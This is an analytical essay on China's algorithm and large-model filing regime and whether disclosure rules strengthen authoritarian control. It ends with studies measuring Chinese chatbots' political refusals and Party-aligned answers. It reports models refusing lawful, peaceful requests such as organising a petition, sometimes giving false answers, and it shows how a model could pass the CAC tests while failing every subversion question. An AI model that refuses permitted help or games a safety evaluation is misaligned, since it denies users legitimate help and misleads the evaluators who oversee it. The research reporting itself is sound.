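# Can transparency and consistency requirements make authoritarian AI governance more effective?

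## What disclosure and consistency rules do for a government

Governments use several tools to keep track of automated systems and the people who run them. An algorithm register is an official list of such systems. An audit mandate requires a company or public office to be examined against a stated standard, and consistency software flags decisions that depart from earlier ones. Campaigners and lawmakers usually defend these tools as ways to hold powerful organisations to account. Some authoritarian governments have adopted the same tools, which raises the question of whether they can also help such governments control companies, officials and information.

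China and Britain both run algorithm registers, but China's gives the state information about companies, while Britain's gives the public information about parts of the state. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compared the two using official documents and published entries. A Chinese company that offers an AI service to the public must send regulators a detailed technical file, of which the public sees only a short summary. British central government departments describe their own algorithmic tools on a website that anyone can search, and no regulator reviews the entries or penalises a missing one. The study examined the registers' design and did not measure whether either works.

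### Who supplies the information and who reads it

The term "algorithm register" covers any official list of algorithmic systems whose makers or users must supply the information in it, regardless of who can read it. Upward disclosure gives information to a regulator or another higher authority but not to the public. Public disclosure lets anyone read it, including journalists, courts, opponents and voters. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, makes a similar distinction between upwards transparency, which lets superiors watch subordinates, and downwards transparency, which lets the governed watch those who govern them. Heald notes that authoritarian states usually deny their citizens downwards transparency.

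The two kinds of disclosure are less symmetrical than their names suggest, because a ruler can read a public website as easily as a journalist can. Publishing a fact lets more people know it without reducing what the ruler knows. In some formal theories of why autocrats censor, publication also makes each of these people aware that the others know.

A publicly searchable register may still give readers little they can act on. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*, compared 8,368 entries from national and international registers. Every register listed each system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American register had a field for how a person could appeal, and only the American and Dutch registers had fields for risks. On average, American agencies completed about 55% of their register's fields. This comes close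 to what Heald calls nominal transparency, where an organisation complies with the rule but the information never reaches people who could use it. Effective transparency needs an audience that can find, understand and use the information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) similarly criticises registers whose designers have no clear idea who the readers are or what they need to know.

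Regulators can also struggle to assess disclosures. Pi and colleagues doubt whether the Chinese authorities can fully verify the technical files they demand.

A register entry contains whatever the company or office chose to write. An audit mandate adds a check by someone else, but its effect depends largely on who hires the auditor and who receives the report. A consistency tool is software that flags decisions, rules or outputs that depart from earlier ones or from a central standard. It might compare a judge's proposed sentence with those in similar past cases. The same software could serve quite different purposes depending on whether the alert goes to the judge, the judge's superior or, at least in principle, the defendant.

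### Control, public welfare and survival

Whether disclosure and consistency rules make a government more effective depends on what "effective" means. It can mean state control, the government's ability to make companies, officials and information systems do what it wants. It can mean better results for the public, such as cleaner air or fewer wrongful decisions. Or it can mean that the regime lasts longer. People often switch between these meanings within an argument, and a single rule can make a government more effective in one sense and less effective in another.

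Suppose a health ministry orders every hospital to report its surgical deaths. The ministry gains control because it can now see which directors have been hiding deaths and replace them. If it then sends better surgeons to the worst wards, patients benefit too. But if it instead punishes any director who reports a high number, directors learn to turn away the sickest patients, so reported deaths fall while more people die. If the ministry publishes the figures, patients can choose safer hospitals, but bereaved families in different cities also learn how many of them there are and may protest together.

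Research on real disclosures finds splits of this kind. James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland measured how much economic data governments release, and in *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* they conclude that releasing data attracts investment but makes mass unrest more likely under autocracy. They also told Kelly (2019), in *Q&A*, that autocracies which release more data face fewer coups, so disclosure can increase one threat to a government's survival while reducing another. These findings are correlations across countries and years. By contrast, Li (2022), in *Transparency and Authoritarian Stability*, studied Chinese local governments and found that transparency redirected grievances and reduced protests. The results may be compatible, since Li looked inside one regime and the other three compared whole regimes.

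A government can also gain control without becoming more likely to survive. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that China has built one of the most sophisticated surveillance and censorship systems in history, yet the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. They acknowledge that surveillance may still have prevented other protests.

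A shortage of public scandals proves little about any of the three. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitised. Those states may fail less often, but Niu suspects that their offices contain failures before outsiders hear of them. We can't tell which explanation is right from a count of public incidents.

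### The ruler's problem with subordinates

Rulers wanted information from below long before computers, because nobody can run a country alone. A ruler has to delegate to people who have their own aims, and cannot see everything they do. Political scientists and economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the superior and the agent is the subordinate. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) lists the usual conditions: the agent knows more than the principal, the two want different things, and the principal has limited means to monitor or punish the agent. Repression does not remove the problem, because even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes.

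When a government regulates a company, the main difficulty is that the company's engineers know what data trained a system and how it behaves, and the regulator has to ask them. Local officials are harder to deal with in one respect, because they often control the reports their superiors rely on. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) describes officials below the central level as wanting both to know what their subordinates are doing and to keep their superiors from learning about their own conduct.

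Suppose a company gains 10 by filing a false report and loses 50 if the regulator catches it, keeping the 10 either way. If the chance of detection is *p*, the company gains 10 − 50*p* on average by lying. At a 10% chance of detection, that is a gain of 5, so a company that cares only about money will lie. At 30%, it is a loss of 5, so the company is better off telling the truth. Lying stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 20%.

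Upward disclosure and consistency tools can increase detection by helping inspectors decide where to look, which is probably their main attraction for a ruler. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies and has the staff to inspect 100 a year. If it picks at random, each company faces a 10% chance of inspection, which is too low to deter lying even if every inspection uncovers the truth. If all 1,000 must file the same data in the same format, software can compare each filing with tax returns, customer complaints and last year's filing. If the 100 most suspicious companies include 30% of the liars, inspecting those companies raises a liar's chance of being caught to 30%. That is enough to deter lying, and the regulator needs no extra staff or higher fines to achieve it.

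The regulator could also leave detection at 10% and raise the penalty above 100, which in theory deters equally well. But a heavier penalty gives the subordinate more reason to destroy evidence or bribe the inspector. Pan and Chen expect the most ambitious officials, who have the most to lose from a scandal, to have the strongest incentives to conceal wrongdoing.

Their evidence comes from the leaked emails of a propaganda department in one Chinese prefecture, a level of government between the county and the province. The department compiled reports on 3,423 online complaints between 2012 and 2014, sent some to the province and kept others for internal use. According to Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China’s anti-corruption drive* (2018), 28% of the complaints concerned government wrongdoing, and only 31% of those went up to senior authorities. Officials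 mostly left things out and seldom falsified anything. Put that 31% into the invented example and a 30% chance of detection shrinks to about 9%, at which point lying pays again. (A share of complaints in one prefecture is not a probability of punishment, so the sum is only an illustration.)

Most of these complaints stayed readable on websites that the prefecture had no authority to censor. Anybody in the provincial government could have looked them up. So public information can still fail to reach the one person with the power to punish.

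Subordinates respond more often when they think a superior might hear about their conduct. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) reports an online experiment with 2,103 Chinese county governments. At baseline, about a third responded to a citizen's request. A threat to report the county to higher levels of government made a response more likely, as did a threat of collective action. The first result fits the arithmetic if officials believed that the threat raised their chance of getting into trouble.

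But they also adapt. If our company can spend 3 on disguising its false report, and the disguise brings detection back down to 10%, lying earns 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 and is worthwhile again. Heald cites the economist Andrea Prat's warning that closer monitoring can produce apparent conformity without better performance, and can reduce efficiency when subordinates know more than their superiors. Public disclosure has a similar drawback. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* discusses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's worry that people who expect the public to read everything they write will distort the truth, for instance by writing references too bland to be informative.

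### A consistent decision can still be wrong

The deterrence example doesn't depend on the rule being good. The calculation is the same whether the company is hiding a safety defect or failing to delete criticism of a mayor.

Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. A decision can match earlier decisions or a central standard and still get the facts wrong or treat the person unfairly. Software that only compares decisions with one another can't detect these errors, so a welfare office that refused every claimant born abroad would pass its checks.

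Niu retells an old Chinese story in which Zhao Gao, the chancellor late in the Qin dynasty, brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. Some courtiers kept quiet, some agreed, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Niu treats the episode as a loyalty test, but it could also illustrate a consistency check that uses the wrong standard, so that the people who fail it are the ones who are right.

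Requiring consistent decisions can also make mistakes harder to notice. When two clerks decide the same case differently, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and somebody may look into it. If both must follow one template, they will agree even if the decision is wrong.

Uniformity is useful to a supervisor even when the rule is bad. Someone who supervises 500 clerks cannot know the local circumstances behind every decision. If all the clerks must apply one rule, the supervisor needs to know only that rule and can ask any clerk who departs from it to explain why. Clerks then find it harder to pass off bribery and favours for relatives as professional judgement. The public may also benefit, depending on the rule.

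A uniform rule also gives citizens grounds to challenge officials who break it. In *Rightful resistance revisited*, Kevin O'Brien recalls how he and Lianjiang Li noticed Chinese villagers using the state's own laws, policies and promises against local officials who ignored those commitments. The villagers openly challenged illegal levies, rigged elections and corrupt officials, which they could do only because a rule existed and they knew about it. This tactic works against an official who breaks a central rule, but much less well against a central rule that is itself unjust. A ruler might welcome villagers' complaints about the county because they do some of the ruler's monitoring.

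### Two expectations about power

One expectation is that disclosure strengthens whoever already holds power, because information is most useful to people who can act on it. In an authoritarian state, leaders hold the power to dismiss, fine or imprison. Citizens who learn something damaging cannot vote on it, and often cannot safely publish it or sue over it. Decoding China's *Transparency*, an entry in a guide to Chinese political terms, describes China's use of transparency as top-down supervision rather than a means of citizen participation or accountability.

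Public detail about a system may not help much either. Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez studied six AI systems for policing, surveillance and related uses in democracies and autocracies. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the three had access to more technical detail about a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang than about the licence plate readers of the American company Flock. Knowing how the Xinjiang platform works does not give people the means to challenge it. The researchers use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement, and they found these to be more of a concern in the American and Israeli systems than in the Chinese and Russian ones.

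The opposite expectation is that disclosure creates outside checks that the government cannot contain. Once a fact is public, the government no longer chooses who reads it. Lawyers can cite it, and journalists can compare it with other facts. People who thought they were alone in a grievance learn that others share it, which is how Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland explain the link between data and unrest. The drafters of a disclosure law also don't control how other people use it. *Explaining Environmental Information Disclosure in China* traces that country's rules to state, societal and international actors who saw a range of possibilities in them and sometimes had competing interests. An official may support publication to discipline local polluters, while an activist supports it as a way into politics.

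The disagreement is sharpest over public disclosure. When only a regulator sees what a developer discloses, outsiders have little to work with, and the open question is whether the regulator can verify it. When the disclosure is public, its effect depends largely on whether readers can act on what they learn, and on what the government does to them if they try. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes three ways disclosure rules for AI data fail: the rule requires the wrong information, nobody enforces it, or the disclosure doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands. A regulator that can keep a product off the market is well placed to address the enforcement failure, but readers of a public register have no such power unless a court or legislature gives it to them.

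## How China's algorithm filing system works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can delay the release of a chatbot until its officials are satisfied with the answers. This power grew out of *beian*, an ordinary record-keeping procedure in which Chinese authorities have long required people to put their projects and products on file. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) mentions files on construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car. The procedure was later extended to websites, and the CAC added blockchains in 2019. Most of these files contain a name and a few basic facts, and officials did not intend them as licences.

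An early proposal to file algorithms was meant to serve the public as well as the regulator. In 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu, the legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that neither citizens nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. Liu wanted a register, and later called for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly. While the CAC was consulting on its own rules, another expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. The CAC did not publish most of the contents of its own register.

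### From the 2021 guidelines to the 2025 standard

In September 2021 the CAC and eight other agencies issued guiding opinions on the algorithms behind online services. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) described a three-year campaign to set up a supervision system and make companies take more responsibility. The plan already included filing, which Global Times' *China to set up governance rules for algorithms* (2021) calls "archival administration". According to Pi and colleagues, the opinions also told officials to severely punish any illegal conduct they discovered through filing, so the information a company filed could be used to punish it.

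Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, followed on 1 March 2022. Sheehan traces them to the Communist Party's worry about Toutiao, a news app on which an algorithm picked the stories. Companies had to make promoted content fit "mainstream value orientations" and had to let users switch recommendations off. Article 24 required them to file within ten working days of starting a service. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous study of the filing system, takes this deadline as a sign that the drafters wanted a simple record, since a regulator who hears about a service after its launch cannot prevent the launch.

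The deep synthesis provisions, in force from 10 January 2023, extended filing to AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to companies that supply the technology to other businesses. The technology company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake". The term is also much broader, and Sheehan suspects that Tencent's lobbying may have helped to widen the rules. The provisions technically covered chatbots, although officials signed them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

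Rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They required chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" but changed almost nothing about filing. Article 17 required companies to follow the existing 2022 procedure and carry out a security assessment. The CAC changed its practice far more, and its officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. At first, they assessed this through informal exchanges with each company.

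Written tests came afterwards. As a Chinese lawyer interviewed for Bit Wise put it, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A standards committee published a draft in October 2023 and a technical document in February 2024. The government issued a national standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for getting a large model through the filing process.

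### Which services must file

Services must file if they have "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase predates the AI rules and comes from a November 2018 CAC regulation on security assessments for internet services, which AppInChina (2018) translated. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise them to take specific action.

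The 2018 regulation made companies inspect themselves before launching a new service or feature. It banned no new content, as DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) points out. China Media Project interpreted the regulation as the government's attempt to prepare for political shocks from new technology.

The AI rules repeat the phrase without defining it, and officials apply it broadly. Pi and colleagues found that in practice every AI service open to the public must file, including image generators and models that outside programmers can connect to. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought that even a few products for business customers had been required to file. Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the published filings, that the requirement does not cover companies' internal tools, military research or overseas operations.

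The filing requirement depends more on whether the public can use a system than on how much harm the system could do to one person. A company has to file an app that writes birthday poems if anyone can use it, but probably doesn't have to file a program that helps a factory decide whom to dismiss if only the factory uses it.

### Filing an algorithm

A company in Hangzhou that wants to offer a chatbot to the public across China would usually begin with an algorithm filing, which it completes entirely online. The company uploads its business licence, its website permit and the identity document of its legal representative. It must also name an employee who is responsible for the algorithm, which gives the state a specific person to pursue. The company must provide that employee's identity document and proof of employment, and sign a letter promising to comply. Pi and colleagues report that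 breaches can lead to takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the responsible individuals.

The company then describes the algorithm. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reconstructs much of what this description must include from screenshots in the CAC's user manual. The company must name every open-source and self-built data set used for training, say where each came from, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.

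The longest document is probably the security self-assessment, for which the CAC provides seven templates. A company that recommends videos has to explain how it keeps the content diverse. A company that dispatches drivers or couriers has to evaluate the algorithm's decisions, and our chatbot company has to cover the security of its model and data. All seven templates include questions about risk reduction and users' rights. The company finishes by listing every way users can reach the algorithm, the number of monthly users and the protections for young people.

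Officials check that everything is in order and issue a filing number. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this stage was fairly easy and largely a formality. The company must report later changes within ten working days, and a recommendation service that closes has twenty working days to cancel its entry.

### Filing a large model

The company now needs a second approval, the large-model filing, because its chatbot is open to the public. This filing is much harder than the algorithm filing. The two developed alongside each other, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the meetings and tests the large-model filing involves.

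The company submits a longer self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of the keywords it blocks and a set of test questions. It then creates accounts so the provincial branch of the CAC can test the chatbot before release. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations, which they could not name. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the testers try it again.

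This can go on for several rounds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass simply changes its model and tries again. This means the CAC never has to issue a refusal. A company stuck in its fourth round of adjustments has no decision to appeal and no clear end date. Qian puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months.

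Bit Wise describes an exchange between the CAC and AI companies that continues after release, much like the one the CAC already has with social media platforms.

A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model can use a lighter process called registration (*dengji*), which a local branch of the CAC handles. Our Hangzhou company could have avoided the large-model filing by connecting its chatbot to a model that another company had already filed.

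### How many wrong answers a model may give

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order. Incitement to subvert state power is listed first, and the others include harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include theft of trade secrets, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

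A company's list of blocked keywords must contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500. It must update the list at least once a week.

The company also needs at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. Testers draw random samples from these questions and check the training data separately. The table shows the minimum sample sizes and, in the last column, the number of failures each pass mark allows.

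| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 |
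| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |

These pass marks apply to each test as a whole, with no separate mark for each risk. For example, a company must write at least 50 of its 2,000 questions on incitement to subvert state power. If it writes only 50, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to all 25 and still pass, because it is allowed 100 failures. The refusal test might also miss the problem. If 20 of its 500 questions concern subversion, a draw of 300 would include about 12, and a model can wrongly answer 15 and still pass.

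So a model can pass the written tests while failing completely on the subject the government probably cares about most. I doubt many companies would risk it, though, because the officials with test accounts can ask whatever they like. There is no official information on what they ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would come first. The standard also leaves companies to write their own questions, and the test accounts are the obvious check on those that write easy ones.

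Refusing every sensitive question is not a way out. The 500 questions that a general-purpose model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, as well as harmless subjects such as geography and customs. A company therefore has to produce acceptable answers about politics, and can't rely on silence. (What Chinese models actually say about politics is a separate matter, on which researchers have run tests.)

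Other parts of the standard resemble consumer protections found in other countries. Companies need consent to train on personal information, and they must let users opt out of having what they type used for training. If the opt-out is in a menu, it must take no more than four clicks. The standard also has rules on complaints, children and copyright. But the same standard makes companies police their users for the state, by scanning what they type and suspending people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information".

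### What the CAC and the public can each read

The CAC published the first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. One described Weibo's "hot search" list, which shows users of the Chinese social network the topics attracting the most attention. According to the filing, the algorithm adds together search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

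The table sets the public description beside what the user manual asked companies to give the CAC.

| Subject | What the CAC asked for | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Detailed attributes and a section on the algorithm's strategy | Three kinds of popularity and a coefficient |
| Training data | The name and source of every data set | No such list |
| Personal data | Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information | No such declaration |
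| Risks | A security self-assessment and a section on prevention | Neither document |

The public description doesn't explain how Weibo sets the coefficient or when its staff add and remove topics by hand. Staff need some way to do this, because the 2022 rules require companies to be able to intervene manually in lists of top searches. Sheehan and Du also found no sign that companies had to give the CAC their code or direct access to their algorithms.

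Even the thin public entries are awkward to use. The CAC releases them in batches as Word documents, with no search page, so researchers have to download the files and compile them. Doing this can still be worthwhile. Pi and colleagues found that the AI company DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, so a close reader of the lists could have noticed it seven months before the release that made it famous.

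### Two counts that should not be added together

By November 2025 the register of algorithm filings contained 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. About 67% were generative AI services, and another 20% were generative AI technology for business customers. Of the organisations, 76% had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had filed 33 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had filed 23.

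Large-model filings are on a separate list. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on filings in September and October. These totals include 133 services and 224 applications that were new in those two months.

Our Hangzhou company's chatbot would appear in both the algorithm register and the list of filed services, so adding their totals would count it twice. The algorithm register can also contain the same model more than once. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once as a service for consumers and again as technology for businesses.

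Neither list includes failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell how many services the CAC delayed or how many companies gave up. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since universities and research institutes had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to release them.

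### Record or licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether filing works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials were treating filing more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. On Sheehan's account, the government decides which models the public can use, rather than mainly keeping track of which ones exist.

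Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise tried to settle the question by interviewing several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. They described an algorithm filing close to Zhang's account and a large-model filing close to Sheehan's. Part of the disagreement seems to come from using one word, *beian*, for both procedures.

These interviews are useful but limited. Bit Wise doesn't name the lawyers, and they contradicted one another on some points. Some said companies start the large-model filing themselves, while others said the CAC asks them to. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing. These conflicting accounts may all be true, since practice could differ between provinces and the lawyers agreed that it kept changing.

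Later evidence mostly supports Sheehan on new models. At the end of 2025, Pi and colleagues described filing as approval before release and noted that offering a covered service without a filing number is illegal. Filing also takes two to five months, which suggests that it involves more than registration.

Zhang's description fits registration better. Pi and colleagues say that registration mainly serves record-keeping and involves no substantive approval beforehand. But Qian found that applications built on existing models still waited two or three months, so the process may be somewhat more demanding than it sounds. A lighter process makes sense for a busy regulator, because once the CAC has tested a model, it has less reason to repeat the work for each application that uses it.

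### New duties on an existing register

Once companies had to file, the government could add new requirements without creating another procedure. In 2025 it added the labelling of AI-generated content. That December it published draft rules that would also require filings from providers of human-like AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a person and form a relationship with the user. The 133 new filings in the CAC's November 2026 notice include one such service.

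Three more of the 133 run on the phone itself. These are harder to supervise because conversations don't have to reach the company's servers. The 2025 standard therefore requires the device to carry a keyword library for checking what the model writes, update the library whenever there is an internet connection, and keep safety logs that it can upload or export.

App stores help enforce the rules. Some Chinese stores had already removed apps that broke the rules and begun asking for a filing number before accepting new ones. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (November 2026) reported that Apple had added a page where developers submit their filing information. Developers must provide it when they submit new apps with the relevant features, and they have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing ones. A developer who uses another company's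 model may also need to show an agreement with that company. If Apple refuses to distribute unfiled apps, the CAC doesn't have to look for every one itself.

Live services must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, so in principle any user or competitor can notice if a number is missing.

Local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm that completes filing. Between 2023 and 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000). Qian found dozens of cities offering one-off payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan. These payments could motivate a small company to file more than the threat of a fine does.

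The payments also make the register a less reliable guide to Chinese AI. Local officials like to cite the number of filed models as proof of innovation, and five provinces account for more than 80% of the total. Qian suspects that some of the companies that filed chose their location for the subsidy. A local government that pays for filings will get more of them, whether or not anybody wants the products, and the CAC has to process them all.

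### Whether the regulator can check what it receives

The CAC knows less about machine learning than about controlling online content. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". That was in the register's early days, and Sheehan thinks the officials have learned since. Sheehan and Du had expected this, arguing that the CAC would learn from even a crude register what it didn't know and what to ask for next, much as the government had slowly learned to control social media.

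The CAC also draws on outside expertise, and may consult more than a hundred outsiders on a single regulation. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard included universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. This probably produced tests that engineers can run, but it also means that companies helped set the pass marks for their own products.

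The number of filings also strains the system. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. That August, when 190 models had completed the process, the head of the CAC promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce companies' costs. The CAC has since approved about 40 models a month, rising to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. If each review still takes two to five months, officials have about 130 to 330 services under review at any one time at the more recent rate, besides the registrations.

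How much technical expertise officials need depends on what they are checking. A censor with ten years' experience of social media could ask a chatbot about a banned subject and judge the reply without understanding neural networks. It is much harder to confirm that a company listed all its training data or obtained consent for the personal information in it. A test account is little help with that, so officials have to rely on the company's documents or inspect its records. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures in the standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. The CAC is therefore probably better at checking for political content than at checking some of the protections that ordinary users might value.

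Frequent updates complicate both kinds of check. Under the standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment after an important update, and the rules require them to report changes to the information they filed. Yet Qian found that few developers had ever filed an update. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry under the company's name. The CAC may learn about new versions through private contact with companies, but nobody can tell from the published list whether the model people are using today is the one officials tested.

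## Whether filing controls what Chinese AI says

Chinese AI models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than foreign models do, and their answers agree with the Communist Party's positions more often. The CAC's tests reward this behaviour, but they may not be its only cause. A company that trained its model on censored text, or avoided politics out of caution, might produce a similar model. Researchers have measured the behaviour in some detail but have only partly separated its causes.

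### How often the models refuse

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. Pan and Xu took their topics from Human Rights Watch reports, posts that Chinese censors had removed, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations because a model's answers can vary.

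When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu left the refusals out.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were at about 8%, within the GPT models' range. A false answer is also harder to interpret than a refusal, because the model may lack information about the person.

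The restrictions can affect people who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures agreement with the Party instead of refusals. It asks models political questions and calculates what share of the Party's talking points their answers support. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, CAISI put the share at about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

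CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek's models with 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI expanded its questions between the two evaluations, so the figures don't show that Kimi is twice as compliant as DeepSeek.

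CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China over AI, so other testers' results are a useful check on its own. In August 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing censorship results for new Chinese models.

### The same request in China and abroad

A high refusal rate could just mean a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in different places. They wrote 216 requests and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same petition could be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The table shows how often ten models refused when asked in English.

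| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models (two GPTs, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

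The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although their makers had no Chinese filing to complete. Filing therefore probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the Chinese models' refusal rates on requests about China and on other requests. The American models may treat political organising in China as dangerous for the user, but the experiment doesn't show why they refused more often.

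The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left up a lot of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. This pattern also fits the filing rules, which apply to services with "social mobilization capabilities".

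But the models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests to express criticism, even though these involved no organising. Liu and colleagues then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. The three that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests as involving no organising. So the models could usually distinguish criticism from organising, but still refused much of the criticism.

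Counting refusals misses other ways that models restrict political answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their political answers, for instance by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with only 2% in English. An auditor who tested in English and counted only refusals would be misled about what a user in China sees.

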